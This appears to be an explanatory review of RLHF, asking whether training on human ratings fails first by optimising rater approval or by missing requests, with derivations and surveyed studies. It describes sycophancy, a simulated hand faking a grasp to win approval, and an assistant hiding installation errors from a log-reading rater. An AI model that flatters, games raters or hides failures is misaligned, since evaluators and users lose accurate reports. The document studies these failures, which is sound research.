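# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback fail first by optimising rater approval or by missing the request?

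## Two ways that training on human ratings can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for success. Few people could define a good explanation of how a mortgage works, but most can say which of two explanations is better. Developers turn many thousands of such choices into a numerical score, which they use to train the model.

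RLHF in its present form began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose between short video clips of a program's behaviour and trained the program on their choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied the idea to GPT-3, a large language model, to produce InstructGPT, which became the template for ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several stages of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists it between imitation of example answers and a newer kind of training in which a program checks the result.

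Two common complaints about RLHF are that it produces models that tell people what they like to hear, and that the models don't do what the user asked. Whether one of these problems underlies the other, and which appears first, depends a good deal on the details of the training.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors as raters. A rater is paid to compare or score answers for training, whereas a user makes requests for their own purposes. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate example answers on about 13,000 prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and this starting version is the base policy. Next, the raters ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model is a second network that predicts, as a single number, how much raters would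 like a given answer to a prompt. Finally, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts while an algorithm adjusted it towards answers with high scores. In this last step, the reward model's scores replaced the raters' judgments, and no rater labelled anything.

The fitting relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, A and B for two answers, and r(x, A) for the score of answer A. Then:

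P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

The chance that a rater picks A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by 2.

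The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons therefore fix the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The scores rank answers to the same prompt, but no particular score means that an answer is acceptable. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the one it was compared with. If two answers both ignore a word limit, one still wins the comparison, and training raises the score for whatever else distinguishes it.

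The last step maximises the reward model's score with a leash attached:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an answer drawn from the policy π, and π₀ is the base policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the base policy's. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x). It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows quickly when the policy often gives answers that the base policy rarely gives. β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the base policy.

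This objective has an exact solution, which actual training only approximates:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

So the ideal policy is the base policy with each answer made more or less likely according to its score. If the base policy gives two answers equally often and one scores 2 points higher, the ideal policy gives the higher-scoring answer about 7 times as often as the other when β is 1, and about 55 times as often when β is 0.5. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes the policy towards high scores, depends on the size of the scores relative to β.

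### What the score stands for

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that people discussing RLHF often confuse. True reward is how good an answer is by the standard the developers care about. Human reward is how good a rater judges it to be in the time available. Training reward is the automatic score used in place of the rater's, usually the output of a reward model.

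In their programming task, for example, the true reward was whether a program passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average. The human reward was the judgment of a student programmer who had ten minutes to check the program. The team used the two easiest tests for the training reward because they had seen in a pilot that raters mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

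Raters' choices don't always match the true reward. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Random errors do limited harm because they favour neither answer, so with enough comparisons the better one still comes out ahead. Errors that lean one way do more harm, because if most raters make them, collecting more data only reinforces them in the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a rater who rewards confidence in a wrong answer, and it lists time pressure and ambiguity among the conditions under which raters judge.

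Errors can also arise when the reward model learns from the ratings. In one set of tests, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human raters with a program that compared clips by the game's real score, so the comparisons contained no mistakes and the agent had no human rater to fool. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept the same volley going indefinitely.

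True reward depends on whose preferences define it. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers. Their standard covers explicit intentions, such as following instructions, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful, so doing what the user asked is only part of true reward.

Training on human ratings improves the model on the whole, even though these failures persist or get worse with it. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and judged that the InstructGPT models followed explicit constraints more reliably. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

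### Approval failure and request failure

An approval failure is an answer that gains reward because it pleases or persuades the rater, though it is no better than the alternative and may be worse. The best-known form is sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's view even when it is wrong. A request failure is an answer that does not do what the user literally asked or evidently meant. A careful reader who has the prompt can usually spot a request failure. An approval failure is harder to establish because the reader has to know why the answer scored well, and usually can't tell that from the answer alone.

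Suppose a tenant pastes in a six-page lease and asks, "In 40 words or fewer, how much notice do I have to give? I moved in four months ago." Clause 3 of the lease requires one month. Clause 14, several pages later, raises this to two months during the first year. The rater has three minutes to judge the reply.

| Answer | What the rater does | Correct? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Two months. Clause 14 overrides clause 3 in your first year." | Looks up clause 14 and approves | Yes | None |
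| B: "Only one month! Clause 3 is clear, so you can relax." | Looks up clause 3, stops there and approves | No | Approval and request |
| C: "Two months." | Finds clause 3, takes the answer for a mistake and disapproves | Yes | None in the answer; the rater erred |
| D: A 200-word overview of tenancy law with no figure in it | Disapproves | No | Request only |

Answer B shows both failures. It gives the tenant the wrong notice period, and it earns its reward because a quoted clause and a reassuring tone make it look carefully checked. If raters compare B with C and choose B, the Bradley-Terry fit raises the scores of answers with the features that B has and C lacks. A policy trained on many such pairs would drift from answers like C towards answers like B, and would then miss some requests because it had been trained towards what raters approve of.

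D misses the request and doesn't appeal to raters, so RLHF would tend to train it away. The remaining combination needs a fifth answer, which is A plus a compliment to the tenant for reading the lease so carefully, still under 40 words. If raters prefer that version because of the compliment, optimising for approval has gone wrong even though the answer still meets the request. Each kind of failure can therefore occur without the other.

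### When the request rests on a mistake

What a user asked for can depend on whether the request is read literally or by its intent. One example is the question "Why did Einstein fail mathematics at school?" He did not fail it. A literal answer would give reasons, but the user evidently wants to understand something true about Einstein, so the useful answer is a correction. An answer that invents a reason meets only the literal request. If raters like that answer, it is only an approval failure on the literal reading, but on the intended reading it also misses the request. Which failure appears more common can therefore depend on the reading used.

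Such questions are common. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses real questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false presupposition. The confidence of the five models tested barely distinguished these from sound questions, scoring between 0.49 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) varied how strongly the user commits to a claim, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting it with citations. Models that reason step by step before answering left 26 to 42% of the false presuppositions unchallenged, and 37 to 70% when the user made the strongest demand. The researchers suspect that models treat agreement as what the user wants, but this is a conjecture because they tested finished models from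 late 2025 and did not vary the training. The literal and the intended request are also hardest to separate at the strongest demand. A model that writes an article supporting a false claim has done what the user insisted on, and calling this a failure means putting the developers' standard of truthfulness above the wording of the request.

Correcting the user by default is also risky. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that systems that check a question's premises before answering reject too many sound premises that they cannot prove. A user who was right then gets a correction instead of an answer.

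### The hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post that accompanied the paper by Christiano and colleagues, describes an early case of both failures. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which won raters' approval because it looked like a grasp on their screens.

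In the paper's main experiments, raters watched clips of one to two seconds, took three to five seconds over each choice, and were told to judge only what they saw in the clip. Even a careful rater who applied that rule to the hand could approve the fake grasp in good faith.

The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. OpenAI describes no other change, which suggests that the raters' view caused the failure. This is a single anecdote, though, with no success rates attached. The claim that approval failed first is also complicated by the fact that an untrained robot hand does not grasp anything either. The hand was already missing the request when training began, and training made it look as if it was grasping the object.

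### Four meanings of "first"

So "first" needs defining. It could refer to the order of causes, in which the raters' poor view came before the fake grasp, or to the order in time, in which the hand was failing to grasp before anyone approved of it. For language models, it also matters which failure appears first as optimisation pressure rises and which is most frequent in use.

Testing claims about causes requires interventions. Researchers can give raters more time or better tools, keep everything else the same, and see whether the policy misses fewer requests. They can also replace rater approval with a reward from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer meets a constraint such as a word limit. If the policy still misses requests, pleasing raters cannot be the only cause.

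To find out which failure comes first, researchers can save copies of the policy throughout a training run and test each one for both failures. The tests need to measure change from the base policy, because a language model already misses requests before RLHF begins. If missed requests fell steadily during the run while agreement with users' mistakes rose, optimising for approval would have been the first failure to get worse, even if missed requests were still more common at the end.

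Pressure is easy to confuse with training time. A long run with a large β can finish close to its base policy, while a run with a small β can move far from it in a few steps. Researchers can even apply pressure without training by using best-of-N, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The useful evidence is a plot of both failures against KL divergence, which would show where each begins to worsen and whether that happens before overoptimisation, the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true reward falls.

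Comparing how often the two failures occur requires choosing what to count over. A model can break a word limit only if the user set one, and can endorse a mistake only if the user made one, so a rate per opportunity may well rank the two failures differently from a rate per conversation. Counts from released assistants also don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because those assistants have gone through other kinds of training too.

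The two failures differ in kind under all four meanings. The training objective includes predicted approval, as r(x, y), but not whether the answer did what the user asked. That affects the score only to the extent that raters noticed and valued it, and the reward model learned this from their ratings. Training optimises for approval, and a missed request is one possible result. When optimising for approval caused the missed request, as in answer B, the two failures are not alternatives.

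The two explanations compete only when a missed request has some cause other than optimising for rater approval. The policy may have been unable to do the task, the prompt may have been ambiguous, or the reward model may have scored the answer with little regard to the prompt. The key measure is therefore the share of missed requests that raters would have approved. If it is large, better rating should fix much of the problem. If it is small, raters are already catching most of the misses, and the fault lies somewhere between their ratings and the finished policy.

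## What the mathematics of preference optimisation predicts

The formula for the ideal policy multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that depends only on its score. A kind of answer therefore becomes more common if it tends to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when this happens. They set out to explain sycophancy, but their main theorem applies to any behaviour that a reader could mark as present or absent, including leaving out something the user asked for.

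It helps to have a number for optimisation pressure that goes up as the pressure does. Call it t, where t = 1/β, so that the ideal policy is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(t · r(x, y)). (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for this quantity, the reverse of the convention so far.)

### When a behaviour becomes more common

Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and let w = exp(t · r) be the answer's weight. For any prompt, the theorem is:

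rate after training − rate before = Cov(g, w) / Z

Z is the average weight, and both the average and the covariance are taken over the base policy's answers to that prompt. The covariance is positive when answers with the behaviour have larger weights on average than answers without it. The rate after training is the average of g · w divided by Z, and the old rate is the average of g. Subtracting the old rate from the new one gives the covariance of g and w divided by Z, because the covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages.

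For a behaviour that is either present or absent, this becomes:

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is how often the base policy shows the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it. Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀, which is easier to calculate by hand.

When t is small, exp(t · r) is close to 1 + t · r, and only average rewards matter:

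change ≈ t · p(1 − p) · (mean reward with the behaviour − mean reward without it)

So under weak pressure a behaviour spreads if answers that show it score higher on average than answers that don't.

### A worked example

In one of the paper's prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and mistakenly thinks it can but isn't sure. Suppose the base policy agrees with the user 40% of the time and otherwise corrects them, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer 1.0 and every correction 0.5. At pressure 1, the weights are about 2.72 for agreement and 1.65 for correction. Multiplying by the base rates gives 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09 for agreement and 0.6 × 1.65 = 0.99 for correction, so agreement rises to 52%. At pressure 4, the odds of agreement are 7.4 times those under the base policy, and agreement reaches 83%. The weak-pressure formula predicts a rise of 12 points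 at pressure 1, which is about right, and 48 points at pressure 4, where the true rise is 43.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer 62% of the time. With enough optimisation pressure, a policy trained on this mild preference chooses agreement much more often than the raters did.

Suppose the same user also asks for a source, and the base policy omits it from 40% of its answers. The effect of training on that rate depends on how omitting the source relates to the score.

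| Behaviour | Before training | Pressure 1 | Pressure 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the false belief, which gains 0.5 | 40% | 52% | 83% |
| Omits the source, with no effect on the score | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Omits the source, which costs 0.5 | 40% | 29% | 8% |
| Omits the source, which gains 0.5 | 40% | 52% | 83% |
| Omits the source with no effect of its own, but agreeing answers omit it more often | 40% | 46% | 62% |

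If answers with and without the requested source earn the same reward, the omission rate stays the same however strong the optimisation. If raters notice the missing source and mind, training reduces omissions. If they prefer answers without sources, perhaps because those read more smoothly, omissions grow exactly as fast as agreement does. The theorem gives no reason to expect one failure over the other. Whether a failure grows or shrinks depends on the sign of its covariance with reward, which varies with the raters, the reward model and the prompt.

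The last row of the table matters most for whether one failure underlies the other. Its assumption is that agreeing answers omit the source 70% of the time, since few sources support a false claim, and that corrections omit it 20% of the time. Omissions become more common because raters reward agreement, even though no rater rewards the omission itself. In a case like this, the request failure is a by-product of the approval failure, and someone who looked only at the rate of missing sources would not discover that.

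In the weak-pressure formula, a failure initially grows at p(1 − p) times the reward gap, so which failure worsens first depends on the base policy's habits as well as the raters' tastes. Suppose the policy starts by agreeing with false beliefs 10% of the time, with a gap of 0.5, and omits sources 50% of the time, with a gap of 0.3. Agreement starts to rise at a rate of 0.045 per unit of pressure and omission at 0.075. Omission, the request failure, would worsen sooner even though its reward advantage is smaller.

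Comparing means can mislead at higher pressure, because exponential weights favour rare answers with very high scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine corrections in ten score 0, and the tenth is a superb explanation that scores 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so agreement rises at first, from 40% to 45% at pressure 0.5. By pressure 2, the superb corrections make up most answers, and agreement has fallen to 11%. Shapira and colleagues give a general version of this example. A failure that appears early in training may therefore be gone by the end, and a reassuring result at low pressure may not hold at high pressure.

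### Why a confident policy changes little

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always answers the same way. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy that is confident in its knowledge regardless of what the user believes shows almost no amplification.

This is right about percentage points, but the odds of agreeing still grow by the same factor. With the rewards from the worked example, a policy that agrees with the false belief 2% of the time goes to 3% at pressure 1, 13% at pressure 4 and 75% at pressure 10. A low starting rate delays the failure, but only a policy that never agrees is fully safe. The percentage also changes very slowly for a policy that almost always agrees, so preference training can hardly make such a policy worse, but would need a lot of pressure to make it better.

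The relevant confidence is also the policy's confidence after it has read the user's opinion. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated how far a suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer beforehand, which earlier tests had mixed. They put multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from five families and measured the log-odds of the correct answer over a wrong one, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". The sentence shifted the log-odds by broadly similar amounts whether the model had been sure or unsure. A model that had been sure usually kept its answer because that answer's lead was larger than the shift.

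Firmness gave much less protection in conversation. When the user replied to a correct answer with a bare objection, the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while the versions with further training often gave them up. When the user named a wrong alternative, every version of OLMo 2, an open model, that had further training switched to it on every question in the firmest fifth. This included the version that had only learned to imitate example answers, the usual starting point for RLHF. A developer who asked that version the questions alone would have judged it confident and misjudged how it behaves when a user disagrees.

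### Best-of-N

Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for best-of-N. Let U be an answer's reward quantile, the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than it does. Then:

rate after selection − rate before = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

As N grows, U^(N−1) shrinks towards zero for all but the answers the reward model scores highest. Selection therefore amplifies whatever is overrepresented among those answers.

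In the worked example every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so best-of-N returns a correction only if all N draws are corrections. The chance of agreement is 1 − 0.6^N, which gives 64% for N = 2, 87% for N = 4 and 98% for N = 8. These figures would be the same if the score gap were 0.01 instead of 0.5, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. With a gap of 0.01, RLHF with a KL penalty would barely change the chance of agreement at the pressures above. The two methods shift answers in the same direction in simple cases like this one, but a given reward model can do very different amounts of damage under each.

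Best-of-N is the cleaner way to test a reward model because its formula describes the procedure exactly, while the formula for RLHF describes an optimum that training only approaches.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Optimisation amplifies a reward gap but doesn't create it. To find where the gap comes from, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Only these comparisons can raise the scores of agreeing answers relative to corrections. Let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair. The mixed-pair bias statistic is:

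B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

If there are enough rater choices and they fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in mean reward equals B. B can be positive for users on both sides of a dispute, as long as raters favour answers that agree with whoever is asking. Raters may find such answers kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second effect is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts.

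The sign of B depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer to the other, as well as how often agreement wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they lose 99% of the time. Raters pick agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, yet B is about −0.09, because the lopsided losses outweigh the narrow wins. Agreement should therefore fall, but only under very weak pressure. At pressure 1, agreement in this example rises from 40% to 47%, because training discards the fawning answers and promotes the subtler ones. A developer who relied on the average reward gap would expect agreement to fall.

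Real choices won't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the paper bounds how much the misfit can matter. If all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted probabilities are off by ε on average, the reward gap is at least B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With δ at 10% and an average error of 2 percentage points, B must exceed 0.22, about a 56 to 44 preference, to guarantee that the reward favours agreement. Below that threshold, the reward can favour disagreement even though raters favour agreement, as Shapira and colleagues show with a four-answer example.

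The same statistic works for a missing source, using pairs in which one answer includes the source and the other omits it. B is negative if raters check for the source and care about it. If raters never notice the omission and the answers are otherwise alike, B is near zero, so omissions stay about as common as they were. They become more common only if raters actively like something about the answers that omit the source.

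### How far the predictions held in tests

The theorems assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Actual reward models are more limited and may, for example, give the prompt little weight when scoring answers. The theorems also assume that training on one prompt has no effect on others. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit of agreeing that is rewarded on some questions could spread to questions where it isn't.

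Shapira and colleagues tested how common reward gaps are by adding user pressure to factual questions, either a tentative wrong guess or a challenge to the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, using hidden instructions to support the user or to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 answers with public reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

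Agreement scored higher on average than correction for about 30 to 40% of prompts, and correction scored higher for the rest. The share favouring agreement was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher for challenges than for guesses.

Next they divided the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different model. The rate of sycophantic answers rose with N on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This result fits the theory, but the test is not very demanding, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers. It mainly shows that the gap carries over from one model's answers to another's. A public model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version it started from, but that comparison is looser because Shapira and colleagues did not run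 the training.

The hidden instructions weaken the measurement because the one to agree also included an order not to hint that the user might be wrong, so the two sets of answers may have differed in confidence and warmth as well as in agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not control for length or tone. Their choice of prompts also makes the count a little less reliable. In one prompt they display, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, and it is hard to say what a correct answer would be. The 30 to 40% figure is therefore better read as a sign that such gaps are common than as an estimate for any deployed system.

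### Is sycophancy inherent in preference training?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that sycophancy is "not a fixable bug but a structural feature" of training on positive preferences. In Cheng's account, a rater's idea of a better answer depends on many things at once, and a choice between two answers records very little of this. Agreement with the user correlates with perceived quality and is simple enough to still show up in those choices. Cheng argues that more comparisons can't help, because each one loses the same information, and recommends that developers ask people what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. The position paper has no experiments of its own and cites Shapira and colleagues in support.

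Their results support only part of it. More comparisons from the same raters would not change B. But losing information pushes the reward towards agreement only if raters prefer agreeing answers in mixed pairs. On most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward models preferred the correction, and more optimisation made answers less sycophantic. This should not have happened if the tendency were built into preference training.

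The share of prompts on which agreement rises doesn't determine the overall change, however. If agreement rose by 30 points on 35% of prompts and fell by 10 points on the rest, the average would still rise by 4 points. For more direct evidence, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters before and after preference training. They used three tests of sycophancy: giving up a correct answer under pressure, siding with the user's opinions, and flattering or excusing people who ask for advice. Across the nine comparisons, preference training raised the sycophancy score in four, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left one unchanged.

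Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already between 51% and 92%. At the top of that range, p(1 − p) may leave little room for a further rise, but the 51% score had plenty of room to rise and fell instead. In one of the models, OLMo 3, the largest increase in siding with users' opinions came after preference training, in a final stage that used automatically checkable rewards.

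Two findings in the same paper suggest the opposite. First, in all three training sets, the answers that won comparisons scored higher for sycophancy than the losers on a measure based on the models' internal activity. That measure averages over all kinds of prompts, so it is not the same as B, but the result suggests some bias in the comparisons. Second, many of the example answers were written by larger models that had gone through preference training themselves. Their training could have produced sycophancy that the small models then learned by imitation, but Yang and colleagues could not trace this.

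These models also learned directly from comparisons, through methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. In its standard form, DPO aims at the same ideal policy but might approach it differently. Yao and colleagues found a similar split with DPO, which made one open model, Tülu 3, less likely to give way to a bare objection and made OLMo 2 more likely to. Cheng's claim is too strong as a general statement, because preference training sometimes amplifies sycophancy but can also reduce it.

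### A penalty that restores the starting rate

If the reward gap is the cause, an obvious remedy is to subtract it. Shapira and colleagues ask which policy stays closest, in KL divergence, to the one RLHF would have produced, while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the base policy. The answer is unique. It comes from ordinary RLHF with a fixed amount taken off the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

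penalty = max(0, (1/t) · log(m₁/m₀))

In the worked example this comes to 0.5 at every pressure. Agreeing answers drop from 1.0 to 0.5, the same as corrections, and agreement stays at 40%. RLHF still promotes the better answers within each group.

The penalty also helps to distinguish the two failures. In the last row of the table, where the missing source was a by-product of agreement, penalising agreement cuts omissions from 62% back to 40%, even though the penalty does not depend on whether a source is given. If omitting the source had earned its own reward, the same penalty would reduce omissions only slightly. An experiment that penalised only agreement and then counted missed requests would show how many of them came from optimising approval.

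The remedy only stops training from making things worse. A base policy that agreed with 40% of false beliefs still does so afterwards, and the scores Yang and colleagues measured before preference training suggest that the starting rate can be high. The remedy also needs a detector that can recognise agreement and knows which beliefs are false. Agreement is often implicit, and a penalised policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Calculating a penalty for each prompt would take too much computation at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts, which limits agreement only on average. Shapira and colleagues did not test their own version, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

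### Raters who see only part of what happened

The raters considered so far could read everything they were judging, even if they judged it badly. But many assistants now run commands and search the web, and a rater may see only a log or a final report. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a rater who is otherwise close to ideal. The rater knows what is good, sees part of what the model did, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the model's behaviour by the average value of what might have happened.

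Ordinary RLHF treats these scores as judgments of what actually happened, so it learns how good the behaviour looks and trains the policy to maximise that. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes the standard method as using the wrong model of the rater and hoping it works anyway.

Lang and colleagues prove that this has one of two consequences. Call the amount by which the rater overrates a piece of behaviour the overestimate, and the amount by which they underrate it the underestimate. On average, for any policy:

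how good it looks − how good it is = overestimate − underestimate

If the truly best policy is not the one that looks best, and the one that looks best is not truly best, then moving from the first to the second makes the behaviour look better but actually makes it worse. This widens the gap between apparent and true value. Because that gap equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, the overestimate must grow, the underestimate must shrink, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better than it is, and by more than before. They call the second overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to make its good work visible. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything.

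Their first example is an assistant that installs graphics software while the rater reads the log. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater can't tell a hidden failure from no attempt. A rater who considers the two equally likely scores the empty log −3, so a hidden failure gets a higher score than a visible one. Under the odds rule from earlier in this section, a base policy that hid 10% of its failures would hide 45% of them at pressure 1.

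Making the rater more suspicious removes this incentive but can create another. A rater who is 90% sure that an empty log hides a failure scores it −5.4, lower than a visible error. But the log is also empty when the policy honestly does nothing. If the installation has only a 10% chance of working, the right choice may be not to try, yet the policy tries anyway because an empty log would look like a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues found this behaviour when they simulated the example with such a rater.

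In the second example, the assistant installs a software package, and the log shows nothing if the installation succeeds. The assistant can turn on detailed logging to prove that the installation worked, but this produces pages of output that the rater would prefer not to read. If the rater doesn't trust an empty log, the policy learns to turn on detailed logging anyway.

Giving the learning algorithm information about what the rater can see, and what they believe about the rest, can help, but it doesn't always work. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF went wrong, the corrected version found the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, successful installations produced the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons could show that the rater minded the suppression. The method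 also needs the rater's beliefs as an input, and nobody has those for real raters.

The proof concerns information the rater cannot see. A rater who has the whole record but no time to read it is in a similar position. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the result to evaluators who lack the time or capacity to assess everything an agent did.

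Unlike the covariance theorem, this result singles out optimising for approval. Whenever the policy that looks best is not the best one, some of its effort has gone into appearances, but it may still have done what was asked. For example, the assistant with the long log installed the package. The assistant that suppressed errors had failed at its task before it hid anything, and a rater who saw the error could have asked for another attempt.

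## What human raters choose

A reward model learns from raters' comparisons, so if raters are the source of either failure, their comparisons should show it before anyone trains a model on them. Evidence of sycophancy would be raters choosing answers that endorse a user's mistake over answers that correct it, which the mixed-pair bias statistic measures, and evidence of request failures would be raters choosing answers that left out part of what the user asked for.

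### Predicting which answer wins

Much of the debate goes back to an analysis in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024). The paper examines HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that crowdworkers made for the AI company Anthropic. The researchers had the language model GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness section on two dozen features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and relevance to the user's query. GPT-4 could also rate the two answers as equal.

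They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer the crowdworker had chosen. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the difference in scores with a weighted sum of features. Each feature counts as +1 if the first answer has more of it, −1 if the second does and 0 if they are equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used in the fitting. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, so the features account for nearly as much of the raters' behaviour as a large network could learn.

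No single feature shifted an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points from 50%. Matching the user's beliefs had the largest effect, followed by an authoritative tone, empathy, relevance and truthfulness. Raters therefore rewarded relevance and truthfulness only somewhat less than agreement with the user. When Sharma and colleagues refitted the regression without part of the data, or without one feature at a time, matching the user's beliefs always stayed near the top, though authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher.

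An answer with a 56% chance of winning a comparison has a reward 0.24 higher than the other answer's. If answers differed only in whether they matched users' beliefs, that gap would raise the share of a policy's answers that match from 40% to 64% at pressure 4.

However, the ranking is less clear than it looks. The figure for matching beliefs combines two of GPT-4's questions, one about views the user stated and one about views the user implied, because the regression couldn't separate their effects reliably. Relevance and truthfulness had one question each. GPT-4 also judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", many of which an assistant should go along with. For example, a vegetarian recipe matches the preference of a user who mentions being vegetarian, but it also meets the request. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a preference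 for answers that meet the request.

### Agreeing with users who are right

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used a language model to grade answers from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation) and to label whether the user's claim was valid. The model matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items.

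They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena records the votes of people comparing models on a public website, and Community Alignment records the choices of paid raters in five countries. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
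|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. So the preference that Sharma and colleagues found is real and appears in more than one dataset. But in HH-RLHF, the data they used, it was much stronger when the user's factual claim was valid than when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. In Chatbot Arena the pattern was reversed, and voters favoured the agreeable answer most when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid.

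Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that raters generally like flattery. That seems right, although the gaps they report are raw differences. If agreeable answers also tend to be longer or better written, those qualities account for some of the gap. The earlier regression at least tried to hold them constant.

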